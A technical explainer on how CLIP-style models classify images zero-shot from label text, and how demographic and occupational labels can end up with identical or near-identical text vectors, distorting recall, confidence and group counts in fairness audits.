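# Embedding collisions in CLIP-style models: how demographic and occupational labels come to share nearly the same text vector, and what that does to zero-shot classification

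## How a CLIP-style model uses label text to classify an image

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), which OpenAI released in 2021, is a neural network that scores how well a piece of text fits an image. One of its main uses is zero-shot classification, which means sorting images into classes without training on labelled examples. A user writes the candidate labels, such as "a photo of a nurse" and "a photo of a doctor", and the model picks the one that fits the image best. The user can write any label, including ones that sort people by perceived race, gender, age or job, though the method works only roughly for these.

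The classifier represents each label only by a vector, a list of numbers that the model computes from the label's text. If two labels have the same vector, the classifier can't distinguish them in any image. If their vectors are nearly the same, it may confuse the groups the labels describe.

Many later models keep CLIP's design, including the open-source OpenCLIP and Google DeepMind's SigLIP 2 (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, *SigLIP 2*, 2025). *When Does Sharing Work?* (2026), which builds on SigLIP 2, still describes this kind of training as the dominant way to learn transferable image representations.

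### Two encoders and one shared space

A CLIP-style model has two encoders that run separately. The image encoder turns a picture into a list of numbers, typically several hundred, and the text encoder turns a sentence into a list of the same length. Each list is called an embedding, or vector, and can be thought of as an arrow from the centre of a space with one dimension for each number. Because the arrows for images and texts are in the same space, the model can compare a picture with a sentence directly.

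The image and text encoders process their inputs separately. The text encoder computes the vector for "a photo of a nurse" from those words alone, so the vector is the same for every image. Whether two labels collide therefore depends only on the text encoder and the wording of the labels.

The two encoders start out unconnected, and training connects them. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim et al., 2021) describes training CLIP on 400 million images with accompanying text. At each step, the model receives a batch of image-text pairs and computes the similarity of every image to every text in the batch. Training then adjusts both encoders to raise the similarity of matched pairs and lower that of mismatched ones. This method is called "contrastive" because it contrasts the right partner with the wrong ones. SigLIP 2 uses a variant in which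 the model classifies each image-text combination separately as a match or a mismatch. Neither version includes a list of occupations or races that the model must keep apart, so any distance between "nurse" and "doctor" has to be learned from the captions.

### One classification, step by step

Zero-shot classification has hardly changed since 2021, and a recent survey, *Generative Models* (2026), gives the same recipe. The user first fixes the label set, meaning all the labels among which the classifier must choose. Then:

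1. Write a prompt for each label, usually with a template such as "a photo of a {label}".
2. Run each prompt through the text encoder and the picture through the image encoder.
3. Normalise: divide every vector by its own length, so that all of them have length 1 and differ only in direction. The text vector that now stands for a class is its label vector.
4. Take the cosine similarity of the image vector to each label vector. For vectors of length 1 this is just the inner product: multiply the two lists number by number and add up the results. Identical vectors give 1.
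5. Multiply each similarity by a scale that the model learned in training, about 100 in CLIP.
6. Apply the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each scaled score and divides by the total, so that the results are positive and add up to 1.
7. Choose the label with the largest result.

With v for the image vector and t₁, t₂ and so on for the label vectors, the probability of label k is

p(k) = exp(100 · v·tₖ) / Σⱼ exp(100 · v·tⱼ).

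Radford and colleagues also averaged the text vectors from several templates for each class and used the mean as the label vector. The rest of the procedure is the same.

The factor of 100 is the inverse of the temperature, which controls how sharply the softmax favours the top score. CLIP's temperature starts at 0.07 and settles at 0.01 during training, as Mager, Nassar and Hansen (2026) note in *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning*, so the scale rises from about 14 to 100. This turns tiny differences in cosine similarity into large differences in percentage. The code page for OpenAI's *CLIP* gives an example in which the model compares a picture from CIFAR-100, a collection of small images in 100 classes, with 100 prompts of the form "a photo of a ...". The model assigns 65.31% to snake, 12.29% to turtle, 3.83% to sweet pepper, 1.88% to lizard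 and 1.75% to crocodile. The cosine for snake therefore exceeded the cosine for turtle by ln(65.31/12.29)/100, or about 0.017, and the cosines for all five labels lie within 0.04 of one another. The scale and the softmax change how confident the output looks, but the cosines alone determine the order of the labels.

SigLIP 2 replaces the final softmax with a sigmoid function. According to the usage notes in Hugging Face's *SigLIP2* documentation, the sigmoid converts each label's score into a separate probability between 0 and 1, so the probabilities need not add up to 1. The label with the highest cosine similarity still ranks first, and two labels with the same vector still get the same probability.

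### Exact and near collisions

An exact collision occurs when two different labels, A and B, have the same text vector. If t_A = t_B, then v·t_A = v·t_B for every image vector v, so every image scores the same on both labels.

"A photo of a nurse" and "a picture of a nurse" name the same class, but their vectors differ a little. Differences like this are a natural threshold for a near collision, so two labels nearly collide when their vectors are no further apart than rewordings of one label typically are. For example, "nurse" and "doctor" would nearly collide if swapping one for the other changed the vector no more than swapping "photo" for "picture" does.

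Such rewordings can change a model's results. *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders* (Tran and Rossetto, 2025) compares how seven CLIP-type models ranked about a million video frames before and after small changes to 190 search queries. Adding a full stop to the end of a query changed the ranking. Synonyms and paraphrases changed the top results far more, even though they kept the same meaning. The task was search, but it uses the same cosine scores as classification. Two labels with nearly the same vector may therefore still behave differently, but rewording alone can produce a difference as large as the one between them.

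A fixed threshold, such as "any two labels with a cosine above 0.9", would be simpler but misleading because of the modality gap. *Mind the Gap* (Liang et al., 2022) found that CLIP's image and text vectors occupy completely separate regions of their shared space, each a narrow cone. Texts therefore tend to be close to other texts whatever they are about, and a high cosine between two labels may reflect only that both are text. *Two Effects, One Trigger* (Schrodi et al., 2024) uses the usual measure of the gap, the distance between the average image vector and the average text vector, and found that only a few dimensions account for it.

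The cause of the gap between image and text vectors is still disputed. Liang and colleagues traced it to the state of the encoders before training and argued that the contrastive objective then preserves it. Mager and colleagues tested this by giving two image encoders identical starting weights, so their outputs initially matched, and training them on pictures of handwritten digits. At a temperature of 0.01, the value CLIP reaches, the outputs separated almost at once. This is good evidence that the training objective can create a gap by itself, at least in a small model. The gap is less damaging to classification than it sounds, because any component shared by all the label vectors adds the same amount to every label's score and doesn't change their ranking.

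### The problem as the D3G paper states it

"Embedding collision" is not an established term in this literature, but Hickmon (2025) raises the concern for demographic labels in *D3G*, a paper on a method that adds generated pictures to CLIP's label vectors. Hickmon assumes that the base model can distinguish between similar classes, since it cannot tell apart two classes at the same point in the embedding space. The limitations section says this is "typically not an issue for the broad demographics" in the paper, but distinguishing classes may become harder as they become more fine-grained. For future work, Hickmon proposes comparing the embeddings to make sure they are far enough apart.

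Identical vectors cannot be told apart, as a matter of arithmetic. The claim that broad groups are usually safe, and finer ones less so, is only an expectation, because Hickmon measured no distances between labels to support it. The same paper reports that CLIP did poorly on seven race labels, which is in slight tension with the expectation about broad groups. But the label vectors may be too close together, or the image vectors may carry too little of the relevant information, and low accuracy alone cannot show which.

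Hickmon's demographic labels come from FairFace, a dataset of 108,501 face images, most from the photo site Flickr. Kärkkäinen and Joo (2019) built it because existing face datasets consisted largely of white faces. Its labels cover seven race groups (White, Black, Indian, East Asian, Southeast Asian, Middle Eastern and Latino), two genders, and nine age bands from 0–2 to 70+.

The FairFace labels record how people look to strangers; the people in the photographs were not asked. Three crowd workers judged each face, and the researchers kept a label if at least two of them agreed. They then trained a model on these judgements and rechecked by hand the images where the model and the workers differed. Kärkkäinen and Joo also decided against using skin colour as a stand-in for race, partly because lighting alters it so much. Hickmon mistakenly writes that they did use it. For D3G, Hickmon ran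 the FairFace classifier on a different set of photographs and treated its output as the truth, so the D3G labels are a model's predictions of how strangers would judge each face.

### Labels that become identical before encoding

Before the text encoder runs, software cleans each label and passes it to a tokenizer, a program that splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and replaces each with a number. If two labels come out as the same tokens, they always get the same vector. Exact collisions arise this way, because the encoder is very unlikely to turn two different inputs into exactly the same several hundred numbers.

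According to Radford and colleagues, CLIP lower-cases all its text, so "Polish" the nationality and "polish" for shoes become the same label. Tran and Rossetto found that upper-case and lower-case versions of a query gave identical rankings in most of the models they tested.

Newer models also use lower-cased text. OpenCLIP lower-cases by default, and so does the text tokenizer that Ultralytics documents for SAM 3, a recent model that outlines objects in images. Tschannen and colleagues lower-cased the training text of SigLIP 2 as well. In that model, the collision comes from this cleaning step and not from the tokenizer, which belongs to Google's Gemma family of language models. *Attention is Case-Sensitive* (2026) shows that the Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 tokenizers treat "running" and "RUNNING" differently. Hugging Face therefore tells users to lower-case their labels. Someone who skips that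 step may well get different vectors for "Polish" and "polish", but SigLIP 2 was not trained on capitalised text.

A later CLIP tokenizer has an optional cleaning mode that deletes all punctuation, including hyphens. This mode turns "a photo of a 3-9 year old" into "a photo of a 39 year old", so a label for young children becomes identical to a label for people near forty.

Two classes can share a name even before the label text is cleaned. Radford and colleagues give an example from ImageNet, a standard image-recognition dataset, where one class called "crane" is the bird and another is the construction machine. The same could happen with "Indian" in a label set that used the word both for people from India and for Native Americans.

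The other certain way for two labels to collide exactly is for the software to truncate them when they differ only after the cut. The CLIP paper gives a limit of 76 tokens, but the released code has 77 positions, two of which hold the start and end markers, leaving 75 for the label. SigLIP 2 has 64. OpenAI's tokenizer raises an error when a text is too long unless the user turns on truncation, whereas OpenCLIP truncates it automatically. "A photo of a nurse" is far below the limit, so this matters only to people who use paragraph-length descriptions as labels.

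Long labels probably cause problems well before they reach the length at which the model cuts them off. *Long-CLIP* (2024) tested CLIP with captions of increasing length and found that its success at retrieving the right match grew only slowly beyond about 20 tokens. A difference late in a long label may therefore have little effect, though the test measured retrieval, not the distance between labels. Fine-tuned variants now accept up to 248 tokens, and *β-CLIP* (2025) describes that extension as increasingly common. It is not universal, though. *CLIP Is Shortsighted* (2026) lists SigLIP 2 among the successors whose developers generally did not consider performance on longer texts.

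None of this affects the FairFace labels. The seven race names, two genders and nine age bands all remain distinct after lower-casing and punctuation removal, and all are far too short to reach the length limit. If a classifier confuses these groups, the cause must be something other than identical input.

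## What closeness of two label vectors does to a prediction

When a CLIP-style classifier chooses between two labels with identical vectors, it misclassifies every image from one of the two groups. It may lose no accuracy if the vectors are only close, but this depends more on the direction of the difference between them than on its size.

### The rule for two labels

Take a classifier with only two labels, A and B. An image with vector v gets label A if v·t_A is larger than v·t_B, which amounts to a single test:

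label A if v·(t_A − t_B) > 0, otherwise label B.

The vector in brackets, d for short, runs from label B to label A. Its direction is called the difference direction, and the classifier sorts images by their inner product with d. In *Benchmarking CLIP for Zero-Shot Face and Periocular Gender Estimation*, Alonso-Fernandez, Hernandez-Diaz and colleagues (2026) subtract the vector for a female prompt from the vector for a male one, and classify an image as male if its inner product with the result is above zero. With more than two labels, the same test applies to each pair, and the predicted label is the one that beats every other.

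Because both label vectors have length 1, the boundary between the two labels runs through the centre of the space, halfway between the vectors. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* describes the zero-shot classifier as a logistic regression with no bias term. Logistic regression separates classes with a flat boundary, and the bias term is a constant that lets the boundary shift to fit the data. Without a bias term, the label texts alone determine where the boundary lies, and moving it requires adding a threshold by hand.

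The length of d limits how far apart the two scores can be. Multiplying out gives |d|² = 1 + 1 − 2 t_A·t_B, so

|d| = √(2 − 2cos),

where cos is the cosine similarity of the two labels. The inner product of d with a vector of length 1 is never larger than |d|. No image can therefore score more than √(2 − 2cos) higher on one label than on the other. For two labels with a cosine of 0.9 the limit is 0.45, for a cosine of 0.98 it is 0.2, and for 0.9998 it is 0.02.

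An image reaches that limit only if its vector points exactly along the difference direction. In general, the score difference is |d| × (v·u), where u is d scaled to length 1. The length |d| is the same for every image, but the projection v·u varies between images, and higher values favour A.

Score differences are small in practice. In OpenAI's snake example, the winning label led the runner-up by about 0.017, and *Delving into the Openness of CLIP* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2022) reports a median lead of only 0.005 for the correct label over the best wrong one on CIFAR-100. *Understanding Transferable Representation Learning and Zero-Shot Transfer in CLIP* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2023) offers the explanation that the training signal fades exponentially once the correct text leads by about the temperature, leaving hardly any pressure to widen the lead. With two labels, a lead equal to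 the temperature always gives the leading label a probability of 73%. Under idealised assumptions about the data, the paper proves that a well-trained model gets most answers right by at least about that margin, and it constructs a case in which much longer training adds almost nothing to the margin. In its experiments on real captioned photographs, margins were smaller at a temperature of 0.01, CLIP's final value, than at 0.07.

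### Identical vectors

In an exact collision, d is zero and the two labels tie on every image. The usual function for finding the largest value returns the first one in a tie, so every image gets whichever of the two labels the user wrote first. A rule like the one Alonso-Fernandez and colleagues use, which labels a face male if the score is above zero and female otherwise, would label every face female if the two prompts collided.

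An exact collision between two labels gives one group a recall of 100% and the other zero, where recall is the share of a group's images that receive that group's label. Hickmon describes a model that cannot tell classes apart as "completely guessing", but random guessing between two labels would give both groups a recall of about 50%. Overall accuracy can hide this failure. If 90% of the images show the favoured group, the classifier is right 90% of the time.

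When two label vectors are identical, the difference between their scores is zero for every image, so any threshold on that difference gives all images the same label. Changing the temperature doesn't help either, because it only rescales the difference, which stays zero. The image vectors may hold plenty of information about the two groups, but this classifier can't use it.

In a larger label set, a collision harms only the predictions for the two colliding labels. They split their probability equally, so neither can exceed 50%, and the order of the remaining labels doesn't change. If both of ImageNet's "crane" classes kept the same prompt, one of them would have a recall of zero, and the classifier would label pictures of the other classes as before.

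### Why a near collision can be harmless

If two label vectors move towards each other along the line that joins them, their difference d gets shorter but keeps its direction. When d becomes ten times shorter, every score difference also becomes ten times smaller but keeps its sign, so every image gets the same label as before. Two labels with a cosine of 0.9998 can therefore sort images as well as two labels with a cosine of 0.98.

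This holds for the choice between A and B. If there is a third label, C, the move also changes A's and B's scores slightly relative to C's, and a few images near those boundaries may switch. Rounding can also turn a near collision into a tie. Much software for graphics cards stores scores as 16-bit numbers, which are accurate only to about 0.016 at CLIP's usual scores of 20 to 30. Dividing by the scale of 100 gives a cosine difference of about 0.00016, and any smaller difference can be lost.

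Hickmon's proposed distance check would catch exact collisions, but it cannot show whether a close pair of labels still classifies images well. A short difference vector d does harm when its direction has little to do with the groups, when one label has a constant advantage, or when someone relies on the probabilities as well as the predicted labels.

### When wording sets the direction

Part of the difference between two label vectors reflects what distinguishes the groups in pictures. The rest is accidental. It can arise because one word is rarer than the other, is split into more tokens, or appears in captions of a different style. For labels that are far apart, the accidental part is probably minor. In a near collision, the whole difference is no larger than the change an ordinary rewording can produce, so the accidental part may be at least as large as the meaningful part.

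The direction of d then turns away from the direction along which the groups differ. For example, if one job title mostly accompanies studio portraits and the other mostly accompanies snapshots, the classifier might sort people partly by lighting. If d turns by an angle θ, the distance between the group averages along d shrinks to cos θ times its original value, which is half at 60 degrees and zero at 90. A new threshold can't undo this, because the images are now in the wrong order along d.

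When two label vectors are close, the difference between them is more likely to point in a direction that doesn't separate images of the two groups. But even a short difference can point in the right direction, and only a test on images of both groups can show whether it does.

### Offset

An offset is a constant advantage of one label over another, regardless of which group the image shows. It comes from the average of all the image vectors. Each image vector is that average plus the image's own deviation from it, so the inner product of the average with d enters every score difference. A component that the label vectors share cancels out, as with the modality gap, but one that the images share does not, and the classifier has no bias term to compensate for it.

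If the offset is larger than the typical difference between the groups, the classifier assigns most images to one label. For example, Alonso-Fernandez and colleagues measured recalls of 98.8% for men and 54.9% for women on photographs of the eye region alone. Moving the threshold changed these to 82.5% and 87.6%. An offset, unlike a wrong direction, leaves the images in a useful order, so a better threshold recovers much of the lost accuracy.

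Offsets are common across zero-shot classification. *Domain Recentering and Confidence-Weighted Prior Calibration for Vision-Language Models* (Seol, Shin and colleagues, 2026) estimates them from unlabelled images. The method runs CLIP on a collection of images and adds up the probability each class receives, giving confident predictions more weight. It then lowers the scores of classes with high totals and raises the others. This correction alone lifted average accuracy on ten datasets from 64.59% to 68.35%. Some of the gain may have another source, because the method also averages each picture with its mirror image and the baseline figure comes from an earlier paper.

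None of the ten datasets sorts people by demographic group; they cover subjects such as aircraft, flowers, food and satellite images. The correction also treats a class that receives many predictions as one the model favours, even when the collection contains many examples of it. This would matter for people, because in a set of photographs that is 90% men, the correction would treat part of the true imbalance as an offset and reduce it.

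An offset can arise at any distance between labels. If the difference vector d gets shorter but keeps its direction, the offset and the difference between the groups shrink by the same factor, so their ratio doesn't change. A near collision makes the offset larger relative to the group difference only if the accidental part of the wording adds to the offset.

### Probabilities near 50%

Shortening d leaves the labels alone but not the probabilities. With two labels, the softmax reduces to

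p(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−100 · v·d)),

so as d shrinks, every probability moves towards 50%. Wang, Li and Wei (2024), in *Understanding and Mitigating Miscalibration in Prompt Tuning for Vision-Language Models*, prove the general version for two labels: if the scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), a wider spread of scores means higher average confidence. Their experiments show the same effect in the opposite direction. They studied prompt tuning, which uses labelled images to train the part of the prompt around the class name. A common form of it pushed the label vectors apart, including those of classes that were not in the training data. On these new classes the model became much more confident, although its accuracy hardly changed.

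*C-TPT* (2024) compares prompts that give CLIP similar accuracy and finds that the spread of the label vectors is closely related to calibration error, the mismatch between how confident a model is and how often it is right. Prompts with similar accuracy can therefore produce different levels of confidence in ordinary use, as expected from the arithmetic.

Many users keep only predictions above some probability and discard the rest or send them to a person. When two labels nearly collide, such a rule may reject almost every prediction, including correct ones. *Exploiting the relationship between visual and textual features in social networks* (2021) gives an early example of a failing threshold. It used CLIP to sort images into 205 kinds of place, and even with labels rewritten to resemble captions, only 18.2% of the images had a label with a probability of at least 50%. Closeness between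 labels may not be the main cause, because spreading the probability over 205 labels would lower the top value even if no two labels were close.

Models with a sigmoid output, by contrast, may give two nearly identical labels a high probability each. *Language as a Label* (2025), a study of zero-shot posture recognition, notes that SigLIP's confidence reflects how well each text fits the image rather than how likely each class is. A user who accepts any label above 80% would therefore usually accept both or neither, and one who saw only the first label's high score would not know that the second had scored almost the same.

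### A worked example with invented numbers

The numbers in this example are invented and describe no real model or group. Labels A and B have a cosine of 0.98, so the distance between them is √0.04 = 0.2. The projections of images onto the unit difference direction average 0.03 for group A and 0.01 for group B. In both groups, the projections follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.02.

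The classifier puts its boundary at zero. Group A's average is 1.5 standard deviations above the boundary, so 93.3% of A images get the right label. Group B's average is also above it, by half a standard deviation, so only 30.9% of B images get the right label. The offset causes this imbalance because it puts the midpoint between the two averages at 0.02 instead of zero. Moving the threshold to 0.02 gives both groups a recall of 69.1%. The remaining errors come from the overlap between the groups, and no threshold can eliminate them.

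Suppose the wording had turned the difference direction 60 degrees away from the direction along which the groups differ, with the spread unchanged. The averages would be only 0.01 apart, and the highest recall both groups could reach at the same time would drop to 59.9%.

An average A image has a score difference of 0.2 × 0.03 = 0.006. At a scale of 100 this becomes 0.6, which gives label A a probability of about 65%. For an average B image, label A also gets the higher probability, about 55%. The table keeps the difference direction and the images fixed and changes only the distance between the labels.

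| Cosine of the two labels | Distance | Recall, A | Recall, B | Probability of A for an average A image | Share of A images with at least 80% for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.82 | 0.6 | 93.3% | 30.9% | 86% | 63% |
| 0.98 | 0.2 | 93.3% | 30.9% | 65% | 2.5% |
| 0.9998 | 0.02 | 93.3% | 30.9% | 51.5% | practically none |

When the two label vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.98, a user who accepts only predictions with at least 80% confidence keeps one A image in forty. Fewer than one B image in 20,000 passes this filter with the correct label. About one in 650 passes with label A, so nearly all the predictions kept for group B are wrong, even though the filter is meant to keep reliable ones.

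### Counting groups with such a classifier

Researchers often use a classifier to count how many members of each group appear in a collection, for instance to check whether an image generator produces mostly men. The errors for individual images then add up to a wrong total. Teo, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung (2023), in *On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models*, give the formula. If a share p of the images truly shows group A, and the recalls are r_A and r_B, the expected count is

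counted share of A = p · r_A + (1 − p) · (1 − r_B).

If a collection is half A and half B, the invented classifier labels 0.5 × 0.933 + 0.5 × 0.691, or 81%, of the images as A. An auditor using that count would report a heavy imbalance where there is none. As the true share of A rises from 0% to 100%, the reported share rises only from 69% to 93%.

Moving the threshold to 0.02 corrects the estimate for the balanced collection, which then comes out as 50% A, but not for the others. A collection that is 80% A would come out as 61%, because equal error rates in both groups pull every estimated share towards 50%.

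If the auditor knows both recalls, the formula also works backwards:

p = (counted share − (1 − r_B)) / (r_A − (1 − r_B)).

Teo and colleagues tested a correction of this kind on about 2,000 faces from the image generator Stable Diffusion, which crowd workers had labelled by perceived gender. CLIP classified the faces very well, with recalls of 99.8% for women and 97.5% for men. Even so, for the prompt "A photo with the face of an individual", it classified 20.3% of the faces as women, compared with 18.6% according to the workers' labels. The correction brought the estimate to 18.7%.

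The correction works well there because the denominator is close to 1. In the invented example it is only 0.242, so any error in the count grows about fourfold. With 1,000 images, the margin of error from sampling alone rises from about 2.4 percentage points to about 10. Errors in the recalls grow too, and auditors usually have to measure recalls on other photographs, as Teo and colleagues did with a collection of celebrity portraits. If the correction used 30.9% as the recall for B when the true value was 35%, the estimate for the balanced collection would be 41% A. In an exact collision the denominator is zero. The count is then the same whatever the collection contains, so no correction can recover the true share.

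## How training places different labels close together

Training compares texts with images and never compares two labels directly. The distance between "nurse" and "doctor" therefore depends on which photographs came with those words, how often they appeared together, and how the text encoder turns each word into a vector.

### The contrastive loss

CLIP's training reduces a number called the contrastive loss. Take a batch of N image-text pairs, with vᵢ for the vector of image i, tᵢ for the vector of its caption and τ for the temperature. The loss is the average of two terms:

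image to text: −(1/N) Σᵢ ln [ exp(vᵢ·tᵢ/τ) / Σₖ exp(vᵢ·tₖ/τ) ]

text to image: −(1/N) Σᵢ ln [ exp(vᵢ·tᵢ/τ) / Σₖ exp(vₖ·tᵢ/τ) ]

The fraction in the first term is the softmax probability from zero-shot classification, with the N captions of the batch as the label set. This term falls when an image vector moves towards its own caption and away from the other captions, and the second term falls when a caption vector moves towards its own image and away from the other images. *It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) also describes one denominator as a sum over texts and the other as a sum over images. Neither sum includes a product of two text vectors.

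The derivative of the loss shows what happens to a single caption. If a training step could move tᵢ freely, it would move it along

2vᵢ − Σₖ (pₖ + qₖ) vₖ,

where pₖ is the model's probability for caption i when it matches image k to a caption, and qₖ is its probability for image k when it matches caption i to an image. Every term here is an image vector. The caption's own image attracts it, and the images that the model still confuses with that one repel it. Captions about nurses and captions about doctors therefore separate only as far as their images pull them in different directions.

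CLIP was trained on batches of 32,768 image-text pairs, according to *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. With N pairs in a batch, a model that guessed at random would have a loss of ln N, or about 10.4 for CLIP. The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) shows that ln N minus the loss is a lower bound on the mutual information between image and text vectors, which measures how much one reveals about the other. Mutual information is an average over all pairs, so a distinction that matters for very few captions hardly affects it.

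### The ideal score

Suppose the model could give any score at all to each combination of image and text. The scores that minimise the loss then have a simple form, which Uesaka, Suzuki and colleagues (2024), in *Weighted Point Set Embedding for Multimodal Contrastive Learning Toward Optimal Similarity Metric*, restate from earlier work. For an image x and a text y, the ideal score is

g(x, y) = ln [ p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y)) ] + constant.

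The fraction is how often the image and the text occur together, divided by how often they would do so by chance. Its logarithm is called pointwise mutual information. If a caption accompanies a kind of image ten times as often as it would by chance, the score is ln 10, or about 2.3, plus the constant.

The model has to match an image x to its own caption among N captions, where the others are drawn at random from the whole collection. A common caption could easily be one of the random draws, so the best guess weighs each caption y by how much more common it is with this image than in general, which is p(y|x)/p(y). Matching a caption to its image instead gives p(x|y)/p(x), which is the same ratio. The softmax exponentiates the scores to get probabilities, so the score has to be the logarithm of this ratio.

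SigLIP 2's pairwise loss leads to the same ratio: the ideal log-odds of a match are again the pointwise mutual information plus a constant.

For two texts A and B, the ideal scores of an image differ by

g(x, A) − g(x, B) = ln [ p(x|A) / p(x|B) ].

The difference depends only on how much more often this image appears with A than with B, after adjusting for how common each text is overall. If A and B accompany the same images in the same proportions, the difference is zero for every image. The two texts then need the same vector, at least in every direction in which image vectors vary. Uesaka and colleagues don't draw this conclusion, but it follows from their formula.

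Two texts can therefore have nearly the same vector even though they mean different things. Two jobs may be defined by different training, duties and legal powers, none of which are visible in a photograph. If people in both jobs wear the same clothes and work in the same rooms, the vectors that minimize the training loss are close together.

The formula also shows which differences remain. If the photographs for two job titles looked alike except that women appeared in 80% of one title's images and 40% of the other's, the ideal score for a picture of a woman would be higher for the first title by ln 2, or 0.69. For a picture of a man, it would be higher for the second by ln 3, or 1.10. At CLIP's scale of 100, these are cosine differences of 0.007 and 0.011. The two jobs' text vectors would then differ along a gender direction, and the classifier would sort people into jobs by how male or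 female they look.

### Where a real model departs from the ideal

A real score is a cosine multiplied by at most 100, so it can't go below −100, but the ideal score for a combination that never occurs is minus infinity. This limit hardly matters for two labels that both describe people, because a tenfold ratio requires a cosine difference of only 0.023. Two label vectors with a cosine of 0.9997 could in principle produce that difference. Real labels need to be farther apart than that, but the loss doesn't require them to be far apart.

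The number of dimensions is a more serious limit in principle. Uesaka and colleagues arrange the ideal scores in a table with a row for each image and a column for each text. Vectors with d dimensions can reproduce this table exactly only if its rank, the number of independent patterns in it, is at most d + 1. CLIP's vectors have several hundred dimensions, far fewer than the number of kinds of picture on the web. They also point out that "a photo of dogs" fits any number of images, that "a photo of poodles" fits some of the same ones, and that a single point cannot easily represent this relation. When there are too few dimensions to keep every distinction, training should lose the ones that reduce the average loss least, which are mostly rare.

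It is less clear whether this limit reduces accuracy much. Uesaka and colleagues replaced each vector with a weighted set of points and a nonlinear similarity, which removes the rank limit, and their models beat ordinary CLIP on average. But a version that kept the ordinary inner product, and therefore the rank limit, did slightly better at zero-shot classification than the full method (27.25% against 27.04%), so the gains over CLIP probably came from something other than the extra rank. These were small models trained on about three million captions.

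The third departure arises because training has only a finite sample of images for each phrase. If two job titles have 100 captions each, a visual feature present in 10% of one title's images and 5% of the other's appears in about 10 images for the first and 5 for the second, a difference that chance could easily produce. The model may then miss a real difference between the two titles' images or learn an accidental one.

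### How often two labels meet in a batch

Training separates two labels most directly when both appear in the same batch, because each label's caption is then a wrong answer for the other label's image. This seldom happens with rare phrases.

CLIP's training made 32 passes over 400 million image-text pairs in batches of 32,768, which is about 390,000 batches. As an illustration, suppose that two phrases each occur once per million captions, always in separate captions, and that captions fall into batches at random. A batch would then contain the first phrase with a probability of 3.2% and both with a probability of about 0.1%, so both would appear in about 400 batches over all of training.

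| Frequency of each phrase | Captions among 400 million | Share of batches with both | Batches with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20,000 | 20,000 | 65% | about 254,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 400 | 0.1% | about 400 |
| 1 in 4 million | 100 | 0.007% | about 26 |

When two phrases are rare, halving each one's frequency cuts the number of batches that contain both to a quarter. Even in those batches, if the model scores the two phrases equally, learning to tell them apart lowers the loss by only about 0.00004. Averaged over all batches, the reduction is about 0.00000004.

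For a phrase in CLIP's training data, a frequency of one in a million pairs is realistic. OpenAI collected the pairs using 500,000 search queries, including every word that occurs at least 100 times in English Wikipedia, and kept up to 20,000 pairs per query. With 400 million pairs, the average query contributed about 800, or two per million. Common job titles such as "nurse" and "doctor" may well be nearer the top row of the table. If so, rarely appearing in the same batch is a poor explanation for any confusion between them.

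Training can also separate two labels that never appear in the same batch. Photographs of beekeepers pull the vector for "beekeeper" towards visual features such as hives and veils, photographs of welders pull "welder" towards sparks and masks, and thousands of unrelated captions in each batch help to fix both positions. This works badly for labels whose images look alike, because the rest of the batch pushes both vectors the same way. Appearing in the same batch therefore matters most for these pairs.

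Chen and colleagues point out that in a large batch, an image and a caption from different pairs may still fit each other, for instance when two photographs both show a stop sign. The loss treats them as a mismatch and pushes them apart. The same happens with two photographs of nurses. To tell their captions apart, the model has to use something other than the job, such as the room or the number of people.

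### What captions leave out

Chen and colleagues analyse training by dividing the content of each image-text pair into shared features, which are in both the image and the text, and unique features, which are in only one. In their example, the stop sign is shared, while the blue sky and white clouds are only in the image. They prove that a well-trained model gets most answers right, assuming that the image and the text are related only through the shared features and that some pair of encoders can separate different shared features by a clear margin.

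The proof covers only what captions mention. If caption writers leave out a person's age, age is a unique feature of the image, and the proof does not cover age labels. The guarantee is also weaker for rare shared features, because the error bound contains a factor that grows with 1/(p × B), where p is the frequency of the rarest feature and B is the batch size. For a feature that occurs once per million captions and a batch of 32,768, this ratio is about 30. An upper bound can be loose, so a real model may do much better.

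People leave out a lot when they describe pictures. Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, explain this with the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims of conversation, by which speakers give only as much information as the listener needs. Someone posting a photograph writes "at the game today!" rather than that 37 people are standing behind a field. Kamath and colleagues searched LAION-2B, a public collection of about two billion web images with captions, for four kinds of content and checked samples by hand. They estimate that 0.1% of the captions express a spatial relation visible in the image and 1.7% a count. Larger models and more data didn't by default produce the skills that depend on this missing information, because larger collections of web captions have the same gaps. Explicitly asking annotators for the information did help.

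That study covers space, time, counting and negation. Extending it to race, age and occupation is an inference, but other work supports it for race. In *Understanding and Evaluating Racial Biases in Image Captioning*, Zhao, Wang and Russakovsky (2021) examined COCO, a collection of photographs captioned by paid workers. The workers used a racial term for 0.03% of the people who appear white and 0.54% of those who appear Black. In about a quarter of the cases where they called someone white, the caption also mentioned a person of another race. *Cross-linguistic differences and similarities in image descriptions* (2017) reports the same habit in Dutch and German. With a few exceptions, describers called people white to contrast them with somebody else in the picture.

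*Social Perception of Faces in a Vision-Language Model* (2024) compared CLIP's scores for "a photo of a person" and "a photo of a white person" on faces labelled as white. The prompt without a race scored higher for 51%, 54% and 33% of the faces in three datasets. For Black and Asian faces, the prompt that named the race usually scored higher. This pattern would follow from the ideal score if "person" mostly accompanies images of white people in the training data and "white person" is rarely written.

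English has more everyday words that reveal gender than words that reveal age. *Uncurated Image-Text Datasets* (2023) lists more than forty for gender, including "he", "wife", "waiter" and "policewoman", but only ten for age, such as "baby", "teenager" and "elderly". None of the ten corresponds to a band like 30–39. In the same paper's tests, CLIP ranked an image's own caption first among several thousand for about 44% of images of babies and children, 45% of those of older people, and 27% of those of adults. The gap may arise because caption writers say "baby" when they see one but seldom say "adult". The paper did not test this, and it notes that babies and older people also take up more of the picture.

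Image descriptions sometimes omit demographic terms deliberately. *Computer Vision and Conflicting Values* (2021) compares rules for alt text, the image descriptions on web pages that are a main source of training captions. Facebook's automatic system used no gender terms and had dropped the word "young", whereas guidelines from two museums recommended mentioning skin tone.

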